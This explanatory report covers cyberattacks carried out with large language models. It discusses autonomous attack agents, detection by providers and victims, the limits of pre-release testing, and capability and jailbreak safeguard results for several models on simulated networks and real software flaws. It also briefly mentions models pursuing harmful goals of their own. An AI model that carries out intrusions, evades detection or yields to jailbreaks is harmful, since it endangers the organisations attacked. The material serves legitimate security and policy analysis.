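# Cyberattacks carried out with large language models, and how this misuse comes to light

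## How language models enter a cyberattack and where they leave traces

Since at least early 2024, criminals, state-linked groups and lone hackers have used large language models to help them break into other people's computers. A large language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text so that it can produce text of its own, including answers, translations, emails and working computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, usually to steal from it, spy on it or wreck it, and security researchers call the person or group behind one a threat actor. Misuse here means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, which excludes cases where a model acts harmfully without anyone wanting it to.

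Most people reach a model through a provider, the company that runs it and gives others access. Some type into a chat window, while others connect their own software with an API key, a secret code that lets the software use the model on someone's account. The provider holds account details, usage data and conversations, together called provider records here. It can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter what goes in and out, and ban accounts. But anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing how it is used. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that attackers who switch to such a model can take their AI use "entirely offline" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

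An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can carry out a series of actions, whereas a chatbot only answers. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes attack software built this way, which works in a loop. The operator sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs the tools, reads the output and picks the next move. It does this against many targets at once.

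### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers start by choosing a target and learning which systems it runs, who works there, and what it has that is worth taking. They then get in, perhaps by tricking an employee into revealing a password or by exploiting a software flaw. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers find or use before those who could fix it know about it.) Once inside, they move from the first machine towards more valuable ones, collecting more passwords on the way, and copy the data they want. Finally, criminals usually extort the victim or sell what they took, while spies may secretly read the target's email for months.

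Defense One (2026) reported that the security firm Check Point had found attackers using AI in some form at every stage of an attack by July 2026, including stages previously carried out entirely by people. The stages themselves have hardly changed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), told organisations that attackers with these tools use the same techniques on the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more organisations. Analysts can therefore still describe much of this activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker techniques. For the same reason, a break-in run by a model can look a lot like one run by a person working quickly.

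### How much of the attack the model does

An "AI-powered attack" can range from an email spell-checked by AI to an attack the AI carries out alone. The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* distinguishes attacks in which the AI assisted a human, worked semi-autonomously, or acted on its own. Three invented cases illustrate these categories.

A fraudster who speaks no Dutch wants to rob a Dutch furniture company. She asks a chatbot to translate a message to the accounts department, and later to explain an error in a program she bought. She sends the message herself, uses the password she gets in reply, and carries out the theft. The model provides text and advice but never accesses the company's computers.

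An extortion gang has a working password for a medical supplier. One member connects an agent to the gang's tools and tells it to find the customer records. The agent searches and reports back, and the member picks a database and tells the agent to copy it. Here the model carries out part of the attack, but a person makes each important decision.

Another gang gives an agent a list of two hundred companies and tells it to get what it can. Overnight, the agent tries to break into all of them, gets into three, copies files from two and drafts the ransom notes. It has run most of the attack, but people wrote the list and will collect the money.

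*AI Hacking Incidents* had logged 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026, classing 197 as assistance, 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as run by the AI on its own. The semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks made up none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to that date. Because these are published reports, part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder. The list also includes frauds with cloned voices and faked video calls, which need no language model and are mostly classed as assistance. Without them, the share of attacks that models carried out at least partly on their own would probably be higher.

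Researchers disagree about when the first fully autonomous attack took place. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported one; the closest case was a Chinese state-sponsored campaign of September 2025 in which, by the provider's account, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In July the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware operation that no human directly steered, which The News International covered in *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026). That same month a Check Point executive said that hacking was not yet fully autonomous. In November Otto (2026) reported a competing claim in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

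The disagreement over whether these attacks are "autonomous" must be partly about the word. Somebody has to want the attack, build or obtain the software, and start it. The Hacker News notes that people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the agent-driven campaigns documented so far. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found much the same in the cases it published in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), where people set the targets and reviewed the output. "Autonomous" is best read as describing who does the hands-on work, since the motive is still human.

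There is less dispute about how this misuse is changing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the November report behind Otto's story, describes threat actors moving past basic prompting to systems of several agents working together. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, roughly how well users set models to work, now separates its high-risk users from its low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does.

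### Can it, will it, and does it help?

Researchers use capability tests, usually in a simulated setting, to find out whether a model can carry out part of an attack. They use safeguard tests to measure how well the model and its filters resist harmful requests. Arguments about AI and hacking often go wrong because people treat evidence of a model's ability as evidence of its willingness, or the reverse. A model that can write malicious code may refuse every time, while one that agrees at once may produce useless code.

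Neither test shows whether attackers actually use the model, or how much more they achieve with it than without it in speed, scale or the difficulty of what they can attempt. This gain is called uplift, and Anthropic's investigators look for it under the headings of speed, scale and depth.

Test results are only a loose guide to real attacks. Bengio and colleagues point out that most evaluations examine isolated skills rather than a whole attack, and that a good score on a task where the model can read a program's source code does not reliably carry over to a target whose code is hidden. Tests can also understate a model's ability, and outside researchers have sometimes drawn more out of a model than its developer's tests found before release.

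In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says that all threat actors use AI and that their operations have benefited. The article mentions attackers whose agents compromised a cloud system, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. That speed is evidence of uplift only if the same people would have taken longer without the agents, and nobody can test that on working criminals. Researchers run uplift studies that compare volunteers who have a model with volunteers who don't, but the results may not hold for criminal gangs. Even a general rise in attacks is hard to interpret because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, it might reflect help from AI or simply better detection.

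The Dutch fraud shows that what a chatbot can do, what it will agree to do, and whether its help made the difference are separate questions. A chatbot can obviously write good Dutch, and it will almost certainly translate a polite note about an invoice. Whether that made the difference depends on whether the accounts department would have fallen for the fraudster's own bad Dutch, and no test of the model can settle that.

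### Who can see what

Evidence of misuse turns up in several places, and each observer sees a different part of the attack. Investigators use this evidence to judge who carried out the attack and whether AI played a part in it. The word "attribution" covers both questions, and investigators can be sure of the answer to one without knowing the answer to the other.

**The provider's records.** The provider can read what the user asked for and what the model answered, sometimes over weeks, so it can follow a developing attack more closely than anyone else. But it may not learn whether a stolen password worked, and it can't see what the same person does with a competitor's model or an open-weight one. Stolen API keys make it harder to tell who is responsible, because the activity appears to belong to the key's rightful owner. Anthropic describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely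 on such keys. Outsiders see only what the provider publishes, and Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

**The victim's systems.** Logs at the victim can show which accounts the intruder used, which machines they reached and what they copied. From these, defenders draw indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as a file or a network address that help others recognise the same attack. The logs rarely show whether a person or a model was at work, but speed is a clue. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the bureau's label for AI) lists quick decisions and rapid changes to failed attempts as common signs of an agent. The Google analysts in Otto's story also found that automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. But attackers have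 automated parts of their work for decades, so speed is stronger evidence of automation than of a language model. Where the model only gave advice, the victim may find no trace of it, as with the furniture company, which has only an email in decent Dutch.

**The malicious code.** Some malicious programs contact a model while they run, as Google reported in 2025. An analyst who takes such a program apart can see the connection, which is about the strongest evidence that code can provide. More often, analysts infer from the style of the code or its comments that a model wrote it. *AI Hacking Incidents* can grade a case "confirmed" when the program calls a model, but "strong" at best when the code only looks model-written. Neither kind of trace shows who ran the program or how much work the model saved them.

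**The attacker's own machine** may hold conversations, instructions, target lists and stolen files, which together come closest to a full account of the attack. Outsiders see this evidence only when attackers are careless or police seize their equipment, so it over-represents attackers who make mistakes or get caught. Systems exposed to the internet can also be hard to interpret. The Hacker News cites a search that found 8,427 exposed control panels for ARTEX, an AI attack tool, 7,596 of which first appeared after the tool's main download page had come down. Some of those panels belong to researchers.

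Criminal forums and shops show what buyers want, what they pay and what they complain about. They are poor evidence of what the products can do, because sellers exaggerate. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that one service was advertised as an independent model but relied on commercial ones.

Court records can tie a named person to an act, and the defence has a chance to contest the evidence, whereas claims in a company's blog post are rarely tested this way. But court records appear late and cover only people whom police can reach, which excludes most hackers working for a foreign state. Prosecutors must prove the break-in but not what software was used, so the records may not mention a language model even if it did much of the work.

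Few organisations can observe attacks from more than one of these places. Google is one that can. For its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on investigations at victims by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, activity in Google's own model Gemini, and separate research. Governments can also combine sources, but they don't always share the result. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI attack frameworks, but it gave no count and didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins.

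### Why one request seldom shows intent

Much of the difficulty for providers comes from dual use, meaning that the same task or tool can serve both defenders and attackers. Companies hire specialists to attack their systems and find weak points before criminals do, a practice called penetration testing. A specialist and a criminal may ask a model for help with the same flaw in the same words. Attackers began using ARTEX, a penetration testing tool, within weeks of its release in July 2026.

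A security test differs from an attack in that the system's owner has agreed to it. A model can't verify this from the conversation, and a user can lie about having a contract. Knowing who the user is may not settle the question either. Anthropic describes an attacker who had broken into and extorted two companies, and who also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from them for reporting security flaws.

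Providers let many ambiguous requests through because refusing everything that looks like hacking would turn away the people who repair software along with those who attack it. Bengio and colleagues warn that such overly broad restrictions can weaken defence. Providers instead look for intent in the names of the targets, the order of the steps and what the user does with the data. In the invented case of the medical supplier, the request to find the customer records could have come from the supplier's own staff. The later request to write the ransom note rules that out, but by then the gang already has the records.

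## Why misuse might show only after release: the argument and the early forecasts

In the invented case of the medical supplier, the gang's purpose became clear only after it had the records. Some researchers and companies similarly argue that, however carefully a developer tests a model, some misuse will come to light only after the public has it. Models are hard to test thoroughly, they say, and developers can't test the people who will use them at all.

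### The argument

A developer cannot test every use of a language model because nobody can list them all. A model accepts any text, so it may have abilities that nobody has thought to ask for. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-3. Players found ways to make the game discuss any topic, which gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, also asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a job that many people think no machine should do. The largest model, which nobody had built for this task, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program from the US justice system.

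Testing a smaller version first can miss abilities that the full model has, because some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues cite results for three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent.

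Even when testers know what to look for, a failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't carry out an attack. A tester who gets a model to break into a practice network has shown that it can, but one who fails may only have needed a better instruction, better tools or another week. Tests therefore establish the minimum a model can do, while a developer deciding whether to release it needs to know the maximum. Developers can narrow this gap by giving testers advantages that the public won't have, such as a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. But a small team with a deadline still has to anticipate what everyone who uses the model will try for as long as it is available.

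Testers also imitate criminals poorly. They don't need to make money from their attacks, and they attack practice systems built for them, whereas a real attacker can look for the worst-defended company on the internet. They may even measure the wrong skill. Researchers have often tested whether models can write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūté and Swanda, 2025) cites Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails look dubious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply, and such scammers have little use for a more convincing email.

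Misuse also depends on whether attackers choose to use the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at the technology company Cisco, break risk down into what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. A capability test covers the first and only part of the second, because it doesn't measure whether attackers will adopt the tool. They are more likely to do so if it saves them money, lets them attack more people at once, needs little skill and doesn't make them easier to catch.

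AI-written phishing seemed to meet all of these conditions, yet the number of reported attacks did not jump after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The FBI's complaints centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts such attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave out free web addresses. If phishers lost more from that closure than they gained from language models, writing the emails was probably never what limited them. These figures can't show how many of the emails a model wrote, though, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

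Security researchers have misjudged which methods attackers would use before. Since 2013 they have published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a recognition system misread them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using mathematically computed alterations to do harm in a working system, and people who wanted to fool a camera tended to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

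The last step of the argument is that harm can come from many ordinary requests. The Dutch furniture fraud needed a translation and some help with a program, and neither request would have worried a reasonable tester. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask during a break-in, without stating any malicious purpose. Three leading models of 2024 answered at least 90 per cent of them. Refusing would often have been wrong, since the questions also had legitimate uses. A safeguard test that marks each answer separately can therefore pass them all and miss the attack they make possible together.

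These steps are not equally strong. Better tests can find more of a model's abilities, and testers can examine long series of requests as well as single ones. But testing cannot show how many people will misuse a model, because most of them have not yet decided to do so before its release.

### What a clean run of tests allows

Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations with a model and it does nothing harmful in any of them. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure, which here is about 1 in 1,000. If the public then holds 10 million similar conversations, as many as 10,000 of them could be harmful, and this would still be consistent with the test.

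The rule is easy to derive. Let *p* be the share of conversations in which the model does harm. The chance that a single conversation is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. As a check, a model that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 5 per cent, of getting through 3,000 of them without a failure.

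| Clean test conversations | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To get the last figure down to a single failure, testers would need three times as many conversations as the public will have.

The true rate may be well below the upper bound, or even zero. The bound also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. If all 3,000 tests were requests for help with hacking, it covers only such requests. If those make up 1 in 10,000 of the public's 10 million conversations, there will be 1,000 of them, and the bound allows about one failure.

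The bigger problem is that the rule assumes conversations are independent, like balls drawn at random from an urn. Attackers' conversations aren't, because someone who gets a refusal can try again, and someone who gets help can come back for more and tell their friends. If random users would trigger a weakness once in a million conversations, the 3,000 tests have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Random use by the public would trigger it around ten times in 10 million conversations. If one of those ten users is a criminal who notices what happened, that person can trigger it every day. The failure rate in the criminal's conversations is then close to 100 per cent, and the bound of 1 in 1,000 doesn't apply to them because the test never sampled anyone like that.

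Good testers also look for weaknesses rather than sampling at random, so a clean result from them is more reassuring than the formula implies, though nobody can calculate by how much. But the formula counts only failures that a tester would recognise. Testers would record the fraudster's polite note about an invoice as a success, however many tests the developer ran.

### Early forecasts, and what OpenAI saw

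If tests can't reveal misuse in advance, experts might still predict it. After a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, Brundage, Avin and colleagues tried to look about five years ahead in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They expected AI to do work that had needed skilled people, so that more attackers could hit more targets more often. Their main example was spear phishing, in which the attacker researches a victim and writes a personal message. They thought attackers might no longer need to speak the victim's language. They also expected AI to help find software flaws, pick out victims able and willing to pay, and handle conversations with ransomware victims.

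Most of what was forecast has come true, but later than predicted. The five-year forecast period ended in early 2023, when phishing counts still showed no effect from AI. The public evidence of attackers using language models dates mostly from 2024 onwards. In July 2026, Check Point found attackers using AI at every stage of an attack.

When Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, 62 per cent of respondents expected one within a year. Brundage and colleagues warned that such an attack might be hard to recognise, because a successful attack by AI can look like the work of people or of simple automation. This may be their best forecast, since investigators who see an intruder moving quickly through a network still have difficulty telling which of the three is responsible.

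In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate online abuse, so it published the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company watched for misuse during those months, partly by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns.

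The team found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse on public forums. Those who talked about it showed little technical understanding. The team attributed the talk to press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. OpenAI later gave "minimal evidence of misuse so far" as one of its reasons for publishing the largest version of the model.

This was weak evidence, as Solaiman and colleagues partly acknowledged. They divided potential attackers into low-skilled people, moderately skilled programmers and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. Forum monitoring works best for the first two groups, while the third is the most able to misuse a model and has the least reason to discuss it publicly. The team said it couldn't rule out misuse by such groups, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI also had no records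 of how people used GPT-2 after downloading it, since they could run it privately. Solaiman and colleagues expected the danger to grow once someone offered an easy public service for generating text in bulk, but they couldn't say when that would happen.

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through its own service, at first to a small group of users, which let it see what its customers were doing. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports what it found. OpenAI had prepared for misleading political content and malicious code, but the hundreds of people or groups it caught and stopped were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. The company had also limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles. A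 pilot with longer answers showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk.

This is the best early evidence for the idea that release reveals what forecasters miss, but it supports only a fairly modest version of that idea. OpenAI says it had foreseen some of these uses and had only misjudged how common they would be. Neither example it names is a cyberattack, and it gives no breakdown of the hundreds of cases. OpenAI also sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to believe that providing access is a good way to learn.

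In the same year, Ganguli and colleagues predicted that developers would keep finding safety problems after deployment and would deploy anyway, for money, scientific interest and prestige. They described the field as "building the plane as it is taking off". The agreement among these early works counts for less because some of the same people wrote them. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark both contributed to the 2018 forecast and the GPT-2 study. Brundage also contributed to OpenAI's account of GPT-3, and Clark to the paper by Ganguli and colleagues.

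### The British government's forecasts

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published a series of forecasts that draw on classified intelligence as well as public sources. They are easier to check than most forecasts because each uses terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certainly" to mean set ranges of probability.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast how much AI would help different attackers over the next two years. Its scale has four levels, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

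| Part of the attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Tricking people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malicious code and ways to exploit flaws | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
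| Moving through the victim's network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying out data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected AI to help mostly with breaking in and with sorting through the stolen data, and hardly at all with the steps in between. By September 2025, still within the forecast's two-year period, a model was doing most of the work in the Chinese state-sponsored campaign, according to the model's provider. The model could hardly have done so much without helping with those middle steps. The NCSC had assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in AI during that period, and said that this assumption needed monitoring.

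The agency also proposed a way to judge its forecast. If cyberattacks became more numerous, complex and damaging, that would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. This is a weak test because attacks can increase for other reasons, and the Freenom closure shows that they can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved. The 2026 attacks that Sysdig and Google described may already have proved this wrong, depending on what counts as "fully" automated and "advanced". One could argue that people still started those attacks and that an automated attack is not necessarily an advanced one, but the forecast looks much weaker than it did in May 2025. The NCSC's warning in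 the same document that "technical surprise is likely" has held up better.

The newest edition, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC's head has since warned that AI attacks on the country's critical infrastructure are likely by that year, as criminals and states, including China and Russia, make more use of AI. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency thinks attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale.

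The NCSC's successive forecasts have mostly been right about the kind of change AI would bring but too cautious about its pace. In 2024 and 2025, the agency expected AI to improve existing methods more than it would create new ones. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) again predicts that attackers will pursue the same goals with more speed, scale and efficiency. CISA has reported much the same from the United States. But in December 2026 the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which is stronger language than it used about AI in 2024.

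### Misuse without a release

In January 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, challenged the assumption in the argument above that danger begins at public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies that rely on a round of tests just before release. METR argues that this approach suits cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, or employees could secretly use it for their own ends. METR also worries about models that pursue harmful goals of their own, which is a separate problem from misuse by people.

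METR objects to relying on late testing and does not oppose monitoring for misuse after release. But its reasoning is also an argument against waiting until release to find out what people do with a model. Someone could carry out an attack with a stolen copy before the public has heard of the model, and the provider would have no record of the thief's conversations. METR describes no actual cyberattack of this kind, so the objection is hypothetical. It recommends earlier tests, better forecasts of what models will be able to do, tighter security, monitoring of use inside the company, and more openness about all of this. It also wants developers to keep testing before release, which it says can prevent harms such as outsiders using a model for cybercrime.

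Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider a different objection to their view that a model's abilities are a poor guide to risk. Since nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, perhaps researchers should test for as many as possible and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that researchers can't study everything and must set priorities. Later events support the objection more than the reply. In early 2025 they judged chatbots that answer attackers' questions to be a moderate risk, but warned that the risk would rise if attackers could automate the work that follows a break-in. By 2026 attackers were using agents for that work. A test showing that a model could do it would have been useful before then, even if it couldn't show who would use the model or when.

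### Who pays for the lesson

A company that learns about misuse by releasing its models may learn from attacks on other people. OpenAI defends this approach in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It expects AI to improve step by step, so it thinks the way to make the next model safe is to learn from the current one. It accepts that some future models may be too risky to release this way, and says it might offer those only to trusted users or in restricted settings.

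Critics interviewed in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) were unconvinced. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, said gradual release works best when companies release models often and change little each time, but doubted that OpenAI would make such small changes. Much of the disagreement is about the size of these changes. Small improvements limit the harm to early victims and keep the lessons relevant to the next model, while a large jump may cause serious harm and leave the old lessons out of date.

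The harms and benefits also fall on different people. In the furniture fraud, the provider might learn something about invoice scams, while the company loses the money. The company never agreed to take part, and it may never find out that a model was involved. Organisations with old or neglected systems will probably be harmed most often. The NCSC expects a growing divide between organisations that keep up with AI-assisted attackers and the large share that don't.

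OpenAI and Brundage, its former policy head, still disagree about whether the company was too cautious in releasing GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI now describes its caution as "outsized" relative to the model's apparent power. Brundage replied that the gradual release was sensible and that OpenAI had shared lessons at each stage. He wrote on X that the company's new account seemed to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could justify holding a model back. If misuse shows only after release, nobody could produce that evidence before release.

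Releasing a model in stages is a compromise that exposes fewer people while the developer learns about its effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that serious research into a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so the stages have to be long. A small trial can also miss rare failures. If 100,000 trial conversations show no failures, the rule of three still allows for up to 300 in 10 million. That estimate assumes the trial users behave like the public, but vetted users presumably include fewer criminals. The stages may also end sooner than the developer planned. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and kept the model's files private. Someone leaked the files 12 days later, and the company could no longer see everything people did with the model or withdraw it.

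## What tests before release can show

Before each stage of a release, a developer relies mostly on tests to decide whether the next group of users can safely have the model. Capability tests now show fairly clearly what models can do. By December 2026, the strongest models, with their safeguards off, could break through a well-built simulated company network without human help. Tests of safeguards are harder to interpret, and tests of how much a model helps a real person are even harder to run.

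### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

Many capability tests use the format of capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers break into a prepared system to find hidden text, the flag. A computer can check the flag, so testers can run the same exercise many times on many models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines leading models before and after release, sorts its exercises by difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

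The institute also estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this was 16 minutes. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above even the faster trend.

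Each of these exercises tests a narrow skill, while a real intruder has to carry out many steps in sequence and recover when one fails. To test this, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. The improvement could be luck, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The first complete run matters more than either score because it showed that a model could finish the range.

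The Last Ones is an easy target, however. The models start with access to the network, the builders left a route through it, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small and weakly defended networks by itself.

It then built a harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The two newer models solved the range in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts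 the number of completed runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may still fail sometimes. The rule of three applies to failures too. A model that failed 22 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of twelve straight successes. A model that sometimes fails could still be good enough for an extortion gang, particularly when each attempt costs $168.

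The institute set up the range incorrectly, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it intended. They had no passwords, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore little evidence of whether they could break in from outside. It is still relevant to many real attacks, since many intruders start with some access. The gang in the invented case of the medical supplier, for example, started with a working password.

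A more serious limitation is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff to notice an intruder and throw it out, so the skill it tested least was evasion, or avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports results for single skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent in evasion, against 51 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100 per cent both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 per cent. A company with an alert security team may therefore be considerably safer than the perfect score on the Zero Energy range suggests, though many companies have no such team.

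Unlike a real company, the range also has no cloud systems and no employees to trick, which leaves the attacker fewer ways in but less to search through. The institute regards the results as a minimum, partly because both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before, where earlier models had mostly applied known techniques.

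Testing a model with its safeguards off is the right way to measure what it can do. The results show what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a customer could do if the safeguards failed, but not what an ordinary customer can do with the public version.

### Flaws in real software

Testers can avoid some doubts about realism by giving a model real software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several such tests of GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it put together a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days that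 were not part of the test. OpenAI was reporting them to V8's maintainers when it published the results.

Human specialists then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

This kind of evidence is hard to dismiss because the software's maintainers can check each flaw and repair it. But finding a flaw in a browser is only one step in a theft. The attacker must also choose a victim, deliver the attack and make money from it, and the test covers none of these steps.

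OpenAI used the results to decide whether Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of danger in its safety policy. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can take a broad goal, such as breaking into a certain organisation, and devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model at this level. According to Thesis9, the AI Security Institute thinks Zero Energy supports the rating.

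Irregular was more cautious, finding that criminals or other attackers could use Astra to endanger real systems, but that the abilities it observed did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's specialists tested the model on a browser and an operating system, the institute tested it on a company network with no guards, and Irregular used its own targets. Because the targets differed and there is no agreed measure of "hardened", all three could be right about what they tested. The disagreement hardly matters for a small firm with neglected systems, because every tester agrees that the model could attack a target like that.

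### Whether the safeguards hold

In a safeguard test, testers leave the model's protections on and send it requests it ought to refuse, often with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk it out of refusing. They count the refusals. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

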